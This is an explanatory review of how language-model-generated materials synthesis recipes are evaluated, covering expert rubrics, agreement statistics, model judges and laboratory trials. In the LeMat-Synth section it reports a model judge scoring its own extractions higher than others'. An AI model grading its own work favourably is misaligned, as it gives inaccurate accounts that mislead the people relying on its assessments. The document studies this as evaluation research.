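A checklist can avoid broad grades altogether by comparing each point with an expert's answer. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) provides checklists for 11 kinds of professional writing, from legal summaries to clinical notes. In one task, a model explains a materials synthesis. Materials experts developed the rubric for this task, which has 50 examples with an average of six checklist items each.

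For each item, a model extracts the relevant information from both the generated answer and the expert's. Another model then compares the two in both directions. Suppose the expert wrote "1100 °C in air for eight hours" and the generated text contains only "1100 °C in air". Everything in the generated text appears in the expert's answer, so the item counts towards precision. The expert's answer also contains a time that the generated text lacks, so the item doesn't count towards recall. If four of six items pass on precision and three on recall, the scores are 67% and 50%. The F1 score combines them:

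F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 57%

Across all 11 tasks, the models produced something for more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best model's F1 score was only 26.8%. The answers often covered the right topics but got the content wrong. Ruan and colleagues warn that such text can look as if an expert wrote it and still mislead. A recipe with every field filled in but several values wrong fails in the same way. The synthesis task makes up less than 5% of the examples, and the models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well current models explain a synthesis.

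Like other comparisons with a reference, this design can mark down a valid answer. It also requires a lot of expert time at the start. The rubric for one legal task took more than ten hours. The ALDBench criteria were much simpler to write, but a specialist has to judge every answer. Kim and colleagues use a model for the grading in their benchmark, AlchemyBench.

### Measuring agreement between experts

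Experts should grade independently at first, because a discussion beforehand can hide an unclear question. The percentage of matching grades is easy to calculate but can be misleading. Suppose two ceramists each answer one rubric question for the same 20 recipes:

| | Second ceramist: pass | Second ceramist: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First ceramist: pass | 14 | 2 |
| First ceramist: fail | 2 | 2 |

They agree on 16 recipes, or 80%. But each of them passes 16 recipes, so they would often agree even if they chose at random. The chance that both pass a recipe would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both fail it would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.68. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

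κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so 0.38 is fairly poor. The two ceramists agreed on only two of the six recipes that either of them rejected. This low overlap is the main concern because the question is meant to catch rare failures.

The four disputed recipes can then show what to revise. If the ceramists disagree because one allows for a sealed crucible and the other doesn't, the question should mention the crucible. If they disagree about the chemistry, new wording won't settle it, but a laboratory trial might. With only 20 recipes, kappa is quite uncertain, so small differences in kappa between questions mean little.

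In ALDBench, the specialists' average grades for overall quality ranged from 3.2 to 4.1. This may be partly because some were stricter than others. But they also chose which answers to review, and wrote only 236 of a possible 490 reviews, so some may have read better answers. They also disagreed widely about how hard each question was, which Yanguas-Gil and colleagues attribute to specialisation even within this narrow field. An expert in growing metal films may know little about molybdenum disulphide, so a laboratory should choose graders who know the particular material.

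Experts can also want different things from the same text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues found that some scientists asked for full technical detail while others called the same level of detail verbose. A rubric could probably avoid this kind of disagreement by replacing a criterion such as "contains enough detail" with "gives a temperature, time and atmosphere for each firing".

### What experts overlook

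High agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right, because they may all miss the same error. To test their list of error patterns, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten more scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. In a two-hour session, they first commented freely on the model's answers, then reviewed them again using 34 questions drawn from the list.

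All ten scientists noticed without prompting that the model had misinterpreted their papers. They read carefully, comparing numbers and figures with the originals, but only one checked the citations without prompting. When given the list, eight identified invented citation details according to the paper's table, although its text names only five.

The list probably helped, but no group in the study took a second look without it, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, a fairly small open model, which was answering questions about papers, not writing recipes. The scientists also knew the papers better than anyone, so a chemist judging a recipe for an unfamiliar material could easily overlook more.

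The scientists found the 34 questions tiring. A rubric that covers every conceivable error could therefore make graders less careful about the important errors. Software could handle some of the garnet rubric, such as checking whether the masses match the formula, and leave the experts with the questions that need judgement.

### When good work fails the rubric

A rubric can also be wrong. You et al. had the task authors examine all 168 runs of GPT-6 Astra at one of its settings, and a team of physicists checked their reports. The original grading passed 25 runs. The physicists found nine more that should have passed, which raised the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. If all 25 original passes were correct, the grading had rejected nine of 34 good runs, or 26%.

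Eight of the nine wrongful failures came from flaws in the task design, such as unclear instructions or an overly strict tolerance. In one of these, a correct calculation crashed because the task required too large a grid. The ninth was a grading mistake, caused by text-recognition software that dropped the minus sign from a correctly printed energy. The team repaired the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded the affected runs.

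Grading work that is known to be good can expose such problems earlier. For 33 tasks, the team used the relevant parts of the rubrics to grade the physicists' own papers or manuscripts, which scored 96.2% on average. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because the physicists wrote the rubrics with their own research in mind. It also doesn't show whether bad work would pass.

The published procedures for doped Li7La3Zr2O12 would be a harder test of the garnet rubric. If the first question allowed the dopants, both procedures should pass the blocking criteria for extra lithium and final firing, since they include 10% extra lithium and a final firing at 1050 °C. But neither mentions drying the lanthanum oxide, which limits them to 68%, so a laboratory with a pass mark of 80% would reject both. The papers may have left out a routine step, or the drying criterion's weight of 8 may be too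 high.

An expert could check whether a rubric lets bad recipes pass by taking a sound recipe and introducing one error at a time, such as removing the extra lithium or lowering the final temperature. Each altered recipe should fail the rubric question about that error. If it doesn't, the question needs rewording. This method can test only for errors that someone has already thought of.

### Rubrics written by models

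Rubrics take experts a long time to write, so having a language model draft them is appealing. Dhole and Agichtein (2026) tested this in *RubricRAG*, mainly on health questions for which physicians had already written detailed rubrics. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics either with no examples or with physicians' rubrics for similar questions in the prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Physicians' criteria that the model missed | Model's criteria with no match among the physicians' | Pairs of overlapping criteria |
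|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 55.7% | 12.6% |
| Rubrics for similar questions | 41.2% | 41.6% | 17.0% |

A criterion counted as missed if its similarity to each of the model's criteria was below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are rough, because two criteria can mean the same thing in different words, and a criterion that the physicians didn't write could still be useful.

Without examples, the model wrote sensible but generic criteria. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The model's criteria included urgent transfer, as the physicians' did, but omitted details such as working with the staff to arrange transport. A similarly generic rubric for a ceramic would require appropriate temperatures and complete steps, and the garnet recipe without extra lithium could easily pass it.

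Dhole and Agichtein found that models grading pairs of answers picked the better one more reliably with physicians' criteria for that question than with general criteria. Good and bad answers often tied on the general criteria because both met them. However, the bad answers were artificial, written by a model to fit the rubrics of unrelated questions. Two recipes that differ only in their lithium content would be much harder to tell apart.

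Examples from similar questions made the model's rubrics more specific but also more repetitive. One item might reward an answer for recommending a transfer, while another penalises it for failing to recommend one. In a rubric that adds up points, such duplicates count the same error twice.

A chemist could try the same approach with a rubric for a related material. The question about evaporating lithium would suit many other lithium ceramics fired at high temperature, but the one about drying lanthanum oxide would not apply to a ceramic without lanthanum. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and larger ones may write better drafts. An expert would still have to remove questions that don't apply and add those that require experience with the new material.

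## Can a language model replace the expert reviewer?

Expert review is slow. In AlchemyBench, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues built on their 17,667 recipes, an expert needed 23 minutes on average to grade one generated recipe. At that rate, one expert would need about 629 hours to grade a single model's recipes for all 1,641 papers in the test set. Yanguas-Gil notes that the need for human graders has kept such tests small and led researchers to try language models as graders.

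A model judge could replace an expert by giving the grades the expert would have given, or by predicting which recipes produce the target. Experts are sometimes wrong, so a judge could do well at one and badly at the other. Most studies measure agreement with experts because this requires only text and some of the experts' time, while measuring prediction requires someone to fire the samples.

### How to measure agreement

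Two graders can have the same average score and still disagree about every recipe. Researchers therefore often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the recipes:

ICC = V(recipes) / (V(recipes) + V(graders) + V(rest))

V(recipes) is the variance between recipes, V(graders) is the variance that arises because some graders are stricter than others, and V(rest) is the remaining disagreement. An ICC of 1 means that the graders gave identical scores. Near 0, a score reveals almost nothing about the recipe. Suppose an expert and two model judges grade the same four recipes:

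| Grader | Scores | Correlation with the expert | ICC with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1, 2, 3, 4 | | |
| Lenient judge | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Erratic judge | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The erratic judge has the same average as the expert but is useless. The lenient judge ranks the recipes perfectly, and its only error is scoring each one a point too high. Differences between recipes account for 1.67 of the variance and leniency for 0.5, so the share from recipes is 1.67 / 2.17, or 0.77. The leniency matters to a laboratory with a fixed pass mark, because bad recipes would get through, but not to one that only wants the best of several recipes.

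### AlchemyBench

Kim and colleagues had eight researchers from three institutions grade 20 recipes that GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini had written for ten published syntheses. They scored each recipe from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. All eight had experience of experimental synthesis, but two were doctoral candidates and six were at master's level. Their fields ranged from thin films to computer modelling, and their average confidence in their own grades varied from 1.9 at one institution to 4.5 at another.

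The team reports agreement among all eight graders and among the three from the most confident institution. It uses a version of the ICC that ignores differences in how strictly the graders score and applies to the panel's average score, which is more reliable than any one grader's. The last two columns give the correlation between that average and the scores of one model judge, the November version of GPT-4o.

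| Criterion | ICC, all eight | ICC, confident three | Judge vs all eight | Judge vs confident three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Procedure similar to the published one | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Feasible procedure | −0.58 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
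| Suitable tests of the product | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Predicted properties similar to the real ones | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Overall score | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The bottom row looks encouraging, and the paper's title calls the judge "expert-level". Text-similarity measures did much worse than the judge, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.24 against the full panel. The August version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.61 with all eight graders and 0.80 with the three confident ones, so which version looks better depends on the panel. With 20 recipes, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8.

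For silent failures, the feasibility row matters most, because it covers whether a laboratory could realistically carry out the procedure. The eight graders had a negative ICC, meaning they disagreed so much about each recipe that their averages hardly separated the recipes, and no judge could be expected to match those averages. But the three confident graders agreed fairly well (0.70), and the judge's scores didn't correlate with theirs either. The judge did better on materials and on similarity to the published procedure, where it could compare the recipe with the original, but a chemist who asks for a new material has no original to supply.

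One expert is not a very reliable standard in this study either. Dividing the ICC for a panel's average score by k − (k − 1) × ICC, where k is the number of graders, gives the ICC for a single member. For the overall score, the full panel's 0.68 corresponds to 0.21 for one member, and the confident group's 0.75 corresponds to 0.50. A laboratory that replaced one randomly chosen member of the full panel with a model judge might therefore lose little, but mainly because that member's score was noisy.

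Kim and colleagues then used the August version of GPT-4o to grade five model configurations on the test set. The best, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, averaged 3.76 on papers from high-impact journals and 3.89 on the rest. Adding five similar published recipes to the prompt raised the high-impact average to about 4.0. The recipes may or may not have been better, because two of the seven criteria reward similarity to the published work, and copying from related papers would raise those scores even if the product didn't improve.

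### LeMat-Synth

*LeMat-Synth* (Lederbauer, Betala and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and language-model judges on a different task, grading synthesis procedures that software had extracted from papers. The software has produced a collection of 58,000 procedures. Eleven experts with master's or doctoral training graded 80 extracted procedures from 36 papers on seven criteria, such as whether the materials and conditions were right. Four language models also graded them, and 59 procedures received scores from the experts and all four models.

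| Judge | ICC with the experts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.07 |

These values are for single judges and are lowered by differences in strictness, so they would be below AlchemyBench's panel figures even if the judges were equally good. They are still low. Their standard errors are 0.11 to 0.15, so the ranking of the four judges is only tentative.

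The model judges differed from one another more than from the experts. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest average on every criterion, while DeepSeek-V3.2 gave lower averages than the experts on all of them. Overall scores for one extracted procedure for the compound GdCo2, which the human grader had accepted, ranged from 3.2 to 4.9. A recipe could easily pass or fail depending on which model a laboratory used.

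Gemini 3 Flash also favoured its own extractions, scoring them 1.28 points higher than other models'. After the researchers adjusted for the experts' judgement of quality, 0.44 points of that gap remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 showed almost no such bias, and DeepSeek-V3.2 if anything scored its own extractions more harshly. A laboratory can avoid the problem by not using a model to grade its own recipes.

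Despite their poor agreement on individual procedures, all four judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the best extractor, as the experts did. Errors on individual procedures tend to cancel out when scores are averaged over dozens of procedures. A judge can therefore be good enough to compare two recipe-writing systems but too erratic to decide whether a particular recipe should be tried.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have cost too much to run on all 81,000 papers, so Lederbauer and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 to grade the full collection. They then released a "high-quality" subset of 30,000 procedures, each scoring above 3.25. DeepSeek-V3.2's ICC was 0.17, so the subset probably contains many poor extractions and leaves out many good ones.

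The task was also easier than reviewing a new recipe, because the judge had the source paper. Lederbauer and colleagues point out that their system checks whether an extraction is faithful to the paper, not whether the procedure is correct. If a paper gave a firing temperature of 550 °C by mistake, an extraction that repeated it should get full marks.

### Organic routes

Philippe Schwaller's group at EPFL built Synthegy to help chemists choose among synthesis routes that other software has already found. *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation* (Bran, Neukomm and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The chemist gives a target molecule and a request in plain language, such as "early imidazole ring formation". Conventional planning software proposes many routes, and a language model receives each one as text, comments on its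 steps and scores how well it fits the request. One route that formed the ring early got 9 out of 10.

The final paper appeared in *Matter* in April 2026. EPFL's *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step* reports that 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations in a double-blind study and agreed with the system 71.2% of the time on average. It doesn't report how often the chemists agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell whether the system falls well short of a human colleague or matches one.

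Performance depended on both the size of the model and the length of the route. In the earlier tests by Bran and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini did no better than random choice, even on short routes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, and was the only model to make real progress on a target with routes of up to 50 reactions. The others often grouped reactions together and overlooked details, or mistook a reaction's position in the route. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long routes better.

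The 71.2% figure concerns strategy, and a route can form the right ring early, as requested, and still contain a reaction that fails. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review since updated to cover the *Matter* paper, considers agreement with independent chemists fairly strong evidence that a system takes strategy into account. It cautions that such agreement does not show that the model reasons about mechanisms as a person would.

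Some researchers have used a language model to judge feasibility. *Synthelite* (2025) presents a planner in which a language model gets three attempts at each target and writes its own feedback between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the top three routes for eight targets. It tended to score them higher than routes from another planning program, AZF, many of which got only 2 or 3 out of 10. Synthelite's routes may be more feasible, but one language model could also give high scores to the kind of route that another proposes. Chemists' grades for the same routes would help distinguish these explanations, and laboratory trials would help more.

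### One rubric question at a time

Most of these judges had to make broad assessments, such as whether a procedure was feasible. A rubric can make their job easier. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no questions, each about whether a research report or a record of a coding agent at work met one written requirement. Two groups of people independently answered every question and agreed on 90.4% of them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by checking the evidence again.

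They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy when the right answer is "yes" and its accuracy when the right answer is "no". This matters when failures are rare. If 90 of 100 recipes are sound, a judge that passes all of them is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

| | Best model | Best model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 94.5 |
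| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

The best models were about as reliable as the people. This is a much better result than in AlchemyBench or LeMat-Synth, probably in good part because these questions, like the items in the garnet rubric, called for careful reading more than expert judgement. Peng and colleagues also removed about 6% of the original requirements because they were ambiguous or impossible to check. The study included no chemistry, and a recipe rubric with vague questions would probably give worse results.

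The judges made two main kinds of error. Some accepted partial evidence as enough, so they might pass a recipe that mentions lithium loss but adds no extra lithium. Others added requirements that the rubric didn't contain, and might reject a recipe for not using the word "excess".

On the coding records, three of the strongest models mostly made different mistakes, with an average overlap of only 20.6%. Suppose two judges each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and a fifth of the questions missed by either judge are missed by both. Both would then be wrong on about three questions, and they would disagree on about 13. An expert who reviewed only those 13 would catch most of the errors but miss the three shared ones.

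How a laboratory questions the model also affects how well it judges. When Peng and colleagues asked four or five questions about a coding record at once, every model they tested scored lower, often by more than ten points. Scores on research reports, which are much shorter, fell only a little. Taking a majority vote over three to five answers from the same model helped, but further votes added almost nothing, because they can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Telling the model to be strict raised one small model's score on the coding records by 11.8 points and lowered a stronger model's score by 9.2, so a prompt that works for one model may not suit another.

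### Does the judge predict what happens in the furnace?

Agreement with an expert doesn't show whether a recipe works. Van Tilborg and colleagues, at the Paris company Altrove, tested this with their 240 syntheses. They fixed the precursors and amounts for each of eight oxides, then fired every mixture under the same 30 profiles, which differed in peak temperature, time, number of holds and atmosphere. They obtained 233 usable purity measurements.

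The team gave the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, pairs of recipes for the same oxide, without their results, and asked it to pick the one that would give the purer product. They made 3,170 pairs from 229 of the recipes and showed each pair in both orders. They left out 375 pairs whose products were equally pure and scored the other 2,795. GPT-5.6 Sol got 72%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This figure is almost the same as Synthegy's 71.2%, but it measures the judge against the results of furnace experiments rather than chemists' opinions. It may also slightly understate the judge's skill. The purities are uncertain by 1 to 2%, yet the test counted every pair with any difference in purity, so some answers marked wrong on the closest pairs may have been right. For six of the eight oxides, the judge became steadily more accurate as the difference in purity grew.

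### What the judge relied on

The judge could score 72% by understanding each material or by following a rule of thumb, such as preferring the hotter firing. To find out which, the team repeated the comparisons with parts of the recipes hidden. In one version, they hid the target and precursors, so the judge could not tell what material the recipe was for. In another, they showed the chemistry but hid the temperatures and a figure derived from temperature and time.

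The table gives the results for each oxide. The third column shows how closely purity rose with peak temperature, on a scale from −1 (hotter was always worse) to 1 (hotter was always better).

| Target | Highest purity | Temperature and purity | Full recipe | Chemistry hidden | Temperature hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, unpublished | 41% | −0.55 | 62% | 25% | 38% |
| M2, unpublished | 27% | 0.15 | 45% | 57% | 43% |
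| M3, unpublished | 96% | 0.46 | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| M4, one of two forms known | 92% | 0.76 | 73% | 76% | 44% |
| M5, published | 100% | 0.61 | 75% | 71% | 63% |
| M6, published | 92% | 0.79 | 86% | 81% | 71% |
| M7, Li7La3Zr2O12 | 95% | 0.49 | 66% | 69% | 50% |
| M8, published | 83% | 0.85 | 85% | 81% | 57% |
| All pairs | | | 72% | 68% | 56% |

Hiding the chemistry from the judge lowered its accuracy by only four percentage points, while hiding the temperature lowered it by 16. With the full recipe, the judge chose the hotter of two firings 72% of the time. It was most accurate on the oxides for which the hotter firing was more often better, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Much of its success therefore came from the simple rule of choosing the hotter firing.

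The paper gives inconsistent figures for the six oxides from M3 to M8, whose purity rose most clearly with temperature. The abstract gives 68% with the chemistry hidden and 56% with the temperature hidden, but those figures are for all eight oxides. The results for the six individual oxides average 76% with the full recipe, 74% without the chemistry and 59% without the temperature. The main text gives the first two of these averages, while the conclusion gives 74% and 72%, a pair that matches neither the main text nor the abstract. All versions support the finding that the chemistry made little difference for these six.

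Showing the judge the chemistry made a large difference for M1, the only oxide that came out purer at lower temperatures. Accuracy was 62% with the chemistry but only 25% without it, far worse than guessing, because the judge kept choosing the hotter recipe. Nobody had published a synthesis of M1, so the judge can't have memorized the answer and must have inferred something useful from the formula or the precursors. Similarly, hiding the atmosphere cut accuracy for M3 from 71% to 42%.

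For M2, including the chemistry seems to have made the judge less accurate. It was right 45% of the time with the full recipe and 57% without the chemistry. Li7La3Zr2O12 shows a smaller effect in the same direction, even though it has many published recipes. Both differences could be partly chance, but neither suggests that recognising a famous material helped.

A more detailed prompt didn't help either. Across 14 versions, the accuracy of a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed between 71% and 73%, but the share of hotter recipes it chose ranged from 65% to 95%. The 95% came from a prompt with an instruction to put temperature first and a checklist of points to consider, including stoichiometry, milling and cooling. The checklist contained no limits chosen by a ceramist for the particular oxide, so it was much weaker than a good rubric.

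### Published and unpublished materials

The judge was right on 78% of pairs for the four published oxides and 62% for the three unpublished ones. The team left out M4, whose two forms are hard to tell apart. Hiding the names and precursors widened the gap, to 75% against 53%. It should have narrowed the gap if the judge did better on the published oxides because it had read recipes for them.

Temperature is a more likely explanation for the gap than memory of the literature. Purity rose strongly with temperature for the published oxides (average correlation 0.68) but hardly at all for the unpublished ones (0.02), so a preference for hot firings alone would produce much the same gap.

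The gap could also be due to chance (p = 0.11). Seven oxides are too few for this test to reach the usual 5% threshold. There are 35 ways to choose three oxides out of seven, so even a perfect separation between the groups gives a p-value of 2/35, or 0.057. The team says only more syntheses can settle the question.

### When the order changes the answer

A judge that changes its answer when the two recipes swap places is partly guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did this for 9% of pairs overall, ranging from 1% for M8 to 18% for M4. The rate averaged 11% for the unpublished oxides and 5% for the published ones, and across all eight it tended to be higher where accuracy was lower. A laboratory could measure this rate without firing any samples, which makes it attractive as a warning sign of low accuracy.

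The M2 results show why the warning isn't dependable. The judge reversed itself on only 9% of M2 pairs, about the same as for M3 (10%), but it was right on 45% of M2 pairs, which is worse than chance, and 71% of M3 pairs. Swapping the order reveals inconsistent judgments, so it doesn't catch a judge that applies the same wrong rule every time.

### What the test left out

Van Tilborg and colleagues stress that their benchmark is small and that temperature governs most of its targets. Their results may not carry over to materials where precursor reactivity matters more. They also kept seven of the eight oxides secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but this means outsiders can't check the results for those seven.

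The study kept each oxide's precursors and amounts the same throughout, so it can't show whether a judge would detect a missing lithium excess or damp lanthanum oxide. The judge also had to pick a winner in each pair, even for M2, where no sample was more than 27% pure and every recipe was therefore a failure for most purposes. Someone screening recipes before laboratory work needs to know whether the best one is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show.

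### A simulated search for the best recipe

A biased judge could still save time if it put good recipes near the top of the list. To test this, the team first turned the judge's choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each recipe a strength θ. The probability that recipe i beats recipe j is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A recipe whose strength is one unit higher than another's should win 73% of their comparisons. The team then replayed the experiments as if they hadn't happened yet. In each round, a method picked the three recipes it ranked highest, received their measured purities and then picked from the rest, until none remained.

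The main alternative to the judge was a Gaussian process, the statistical method behind GOLLuM. It used five features of each firing and started with no data, so a fixed rule chose three varied recipes for it to begin with. A third method ranked the hottest firings first and broke ties by total furnace time.

In the first round, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the true order, while the Gaussian process did worse than random. By the second round, after three measurements, the Gaussian process had caught up. By the third, it had found more of the three best recipes than the judge, and by the fifth, both methods had found 80% of them. The team concludes that the judge is useful for roughly the first two rounds, or six firings.

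Two scores summarise the whole search. The first measures how well a method ordered the recipes, where 1 means the best came first and about 0.5 means the order was random. The second is higher when a method finds good recipes at the very start. A recipe is good if it reached at least 75% of the best purity for that oxide.

| Method | Order of recipes | Early finds |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.74 | 0.38 |
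| Model judge, shown earlier results | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Hottest first | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Random | 0.51 | 0.26 |

The hottest-first rule was the best way to find a good recipe early, and it requires no language model. But it can do badly on an oxide like M1, where it scored 0.22 on order, far below random. The judge scored 0.67 on M1, so it offered some protection against an unusual material. On M2, however, the rule scored 0.60 and the judge only 0.41, so a chemist with a new oxide couldn't know beforehand which to trust.

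The judge's ordering improved for seven of the eight oxides when the prompt included the three best and two worst measured results so far. The ordering for M1 improved by only 0.004, compared with an average of 0.036, even though M1 was the only oxide whose results contradicted the judge's preference for heat.

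## What happens when the recipes are tried in the laboratory?

The 240 syntheses at Altrove tested a model as a judge, and people had chosen all the firing profiles. Few researchers have had language models write recipes, then carried out those recipes and counted how many produced the target. In July 2026, a team at Johns Hopkins University reported the most direct comparison with a human chemist.

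### A chemist and language models on the same oxides

The team worked on Ruddlesden–Popper oxides, a family of layered crystals with the formula Aₙ₊₁BₙO₃ₙ₊₁. A is a large metal atom such as strontium, B is a smaller one such as titanium, and n is the number of perovskite layers (sheets of linked BO₆ octahedra) between layers arranged like rock salt. The formula is A₂BO₄ when n is 1 and ABO₃ when n is infinite, where no rock-salt layers remain. Chemists know some members well and have never made others, so the team could test both kinds of target with similar chemistry.

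Neighbouring members are easy to confuse. The mixture for Sr4Ti3O10 has only about 7% more strontium per titanium atom than the mixture for Sr5Ti4O13, so a small weighing error could favour the wrong one.

One chemist designed all the human recipes and generated the models' recipes. The team carried out both sets and measured the products by X-ray diffraction, with automated Rietveld refinement. They then gave the results to the chemist and the models for a second round.

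| Targets | Chemist's recipes that worked | Models' recipes that worked | Chemist's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, round one | 83 ± 8% | 75 ± 9% | 8 ± 12 |
| Known, round two | 79 ± 8% | 71 ± 9% | 8 ± 12 |
| Unknown, round one | 17 ± 9% | 22 ± 10% | −5 ± 13 |
| Unknown, round two | 22 ± 7% | 14 ± 6% | 8 ± 9 |

The last column is simple arithmetic. If two rates have uncertainties a and b, their difference has an uncertainty of √(a² + b²).

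The team concludes that humans and models perform similarly. The results are compatible with that, but also with a large gap in either direction. For known materials, the chemist's lead of 8 ± 12 points means the models could plausibly be 16 points better or 32 points worse. If the true rates were 83% and 75%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 400 attempts on each side.

The real number of attempts was much smaller. The published uncertainties match the usual formula for a success rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), if each side made 24 attempts at known materials in each round, and 18 attempts at unknown materials in the first round and 36 in the second. The methods section lists only 21 targets, so some attempts must have repeated a target. Repeats tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the true uncertainties larger than the published ones. Because a single chemist designed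 the human recipes, the study can't show how chemists in general would compare.

The results show no sign that feedback helped. Between rounds, the chemist's rate fell by 4 points on known materials and rose by 5 on unknown ones, while the models' rates fell by 4 and 8 points respectively. All four changes are smaller than their uncertainties, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The gap between known and unknown materials is far too large to be chance. In round one it was 66 ± 12 points for the chemist and 53 ± 13 for the models. Published recipes probably explain part of it, since both the chemist and the models could draw on them. Some of the unknown compounds may also be impossible to make by this method, so a failed attempt at one doesn't necessarily mean the recipe was bad.

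### Failed recipes and an accidental discovery

Several attempts to make Ba2CeO4 gave diffraction peaks that the team could not identify. They worked out the dimensions of a repeating unit that would fit the peaks, but not the positions of its atoms, and left the identification to other researchers.

Attempts at Ba2TbO4, which nobody had reported before, produced a new phase between 1125 and 1360 °C. The peak temperatures that several language models proposed for this compound were all within 100 °C of the chemist's. The team infers that each model's recipe would probably have produced the phase too. The inference is reasonable but untested, and a similar peak temperature doesn't guarantee that the rest of a recipe is sound. For BaCeO3, GPT-5.2 proposed a much hotter firing than the chemist did. The team doubts that the difference would matter, because BaCeO3 forms so readily that a wide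 range of temperatures should work.

In round two, the chemist tried to grow larger crystals of the terbium compound so the team could determine its structure. The recipe called for barium carbonate, potassium carbonate and terbium oxide in a platinum crucible. The barium carbonate reacted with the crucible instead of the terbium oxide, and the crystals turned out to be Ba3PtO5.

This compound has a previously unknown structure type. Its octahedra share corners to form chains, whereas those in A2BO4 form sheets and those in ABO3 form a three-dimensional network. Its formula is BaPtO3 plus two units of BaO, so it fits a series in which each extra BaO unit breaks up the network further.

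The team credits the discovery to collaboration between humans and models, but the chemist wrote the recipe, and it failed to make its target. A rubric with a blocking criterion for crucible compatibility might have rejected the recipe, in which case the laboratory would have missed its most interesting result.

A second accident followed when someone cleaned the platinum crucible in hydrochloric acid and left the acid to evaporate, and crystals of a hydrated barium platinum chloride grew. The written recipe did not mention cleaning the crucible, and the team gives this as an example of tacit knowledge leading to a discovery.

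### Correcting a recipe after a failed firing

Feedback looks more useful in a project led by Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea. *Closed‐Loop Solid‐State Synthesis Planning for Materials Discovery With Large Language Models* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe generator that retrieves similar recipes from 4,407 papers and gives them to a language model as examples. The team first compared its output with recipes from 128 newer papers. GPT-4o graded each recipe from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.10 for precursors, 3.83 for temperature and 4.28 for time.

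The team then asked for recipes for possible battery electrolytes. For LiCr(SeO3)2, the generated recipe called for mixing lithium hydroxide, chromium nitrate and selenium in a 1:1:2 ratio and heating the mixture in air. The researchers heated the mixture at the suggested 600 °C for three hours and got selenium, lithium chromate and chromium oxide, but none of the target compound. When they reported this, the generator recommended lowering the temperature step by step. At 450 °C some of the target formed, along with impurities, and at 400 °C the team detected only the target.

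The failed recipe made none of its target, but it would have scored well in the earlier test. Suppose the reference is the recipe that worked, at 400 °C for three hours. The failed recipe would get 5 points for matching precursors, 5 for a long enough time, and 2 for a temperature that is off by 200 °C. Its average would be 4.0, about the same as the generator's usual score.

Asking the model for the same recipe again would probably not have exposed the problem either. Jeon and colleagues generated each of the 128 test recipes 30 times and found that the precursors and conditions hardly changed. They call this consistency "generation confidence".

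The team also made LiAl(SeO3)2 and CsLiSeO4, neither of which they could find in the Materials Project, a large database of calculated materials. Other chemists had already made a fourth compound, LiGa(SeO3)2, by grinding, and the generator helped find a furnace route. Each of these took three rounds. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the generator doesn't give the exact recipe in a single attempt.

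All four compounds were made, which is a good result for a chemist who can run several firings. It doesn't show how much the generator contributed, because nobody tried to make the same compounds without it. A ceramist who saw a mixture decompose at 600 °C might well have lowered the furnace temperature without the generator's help. The team had also tried two other language models that predict from a crystal structure whether a compound can be made. One predicted that all four could be. The other rated LiCr(SeO3)2 and LiGa(SeO3)2 as unknown or unlikely, but both formed.

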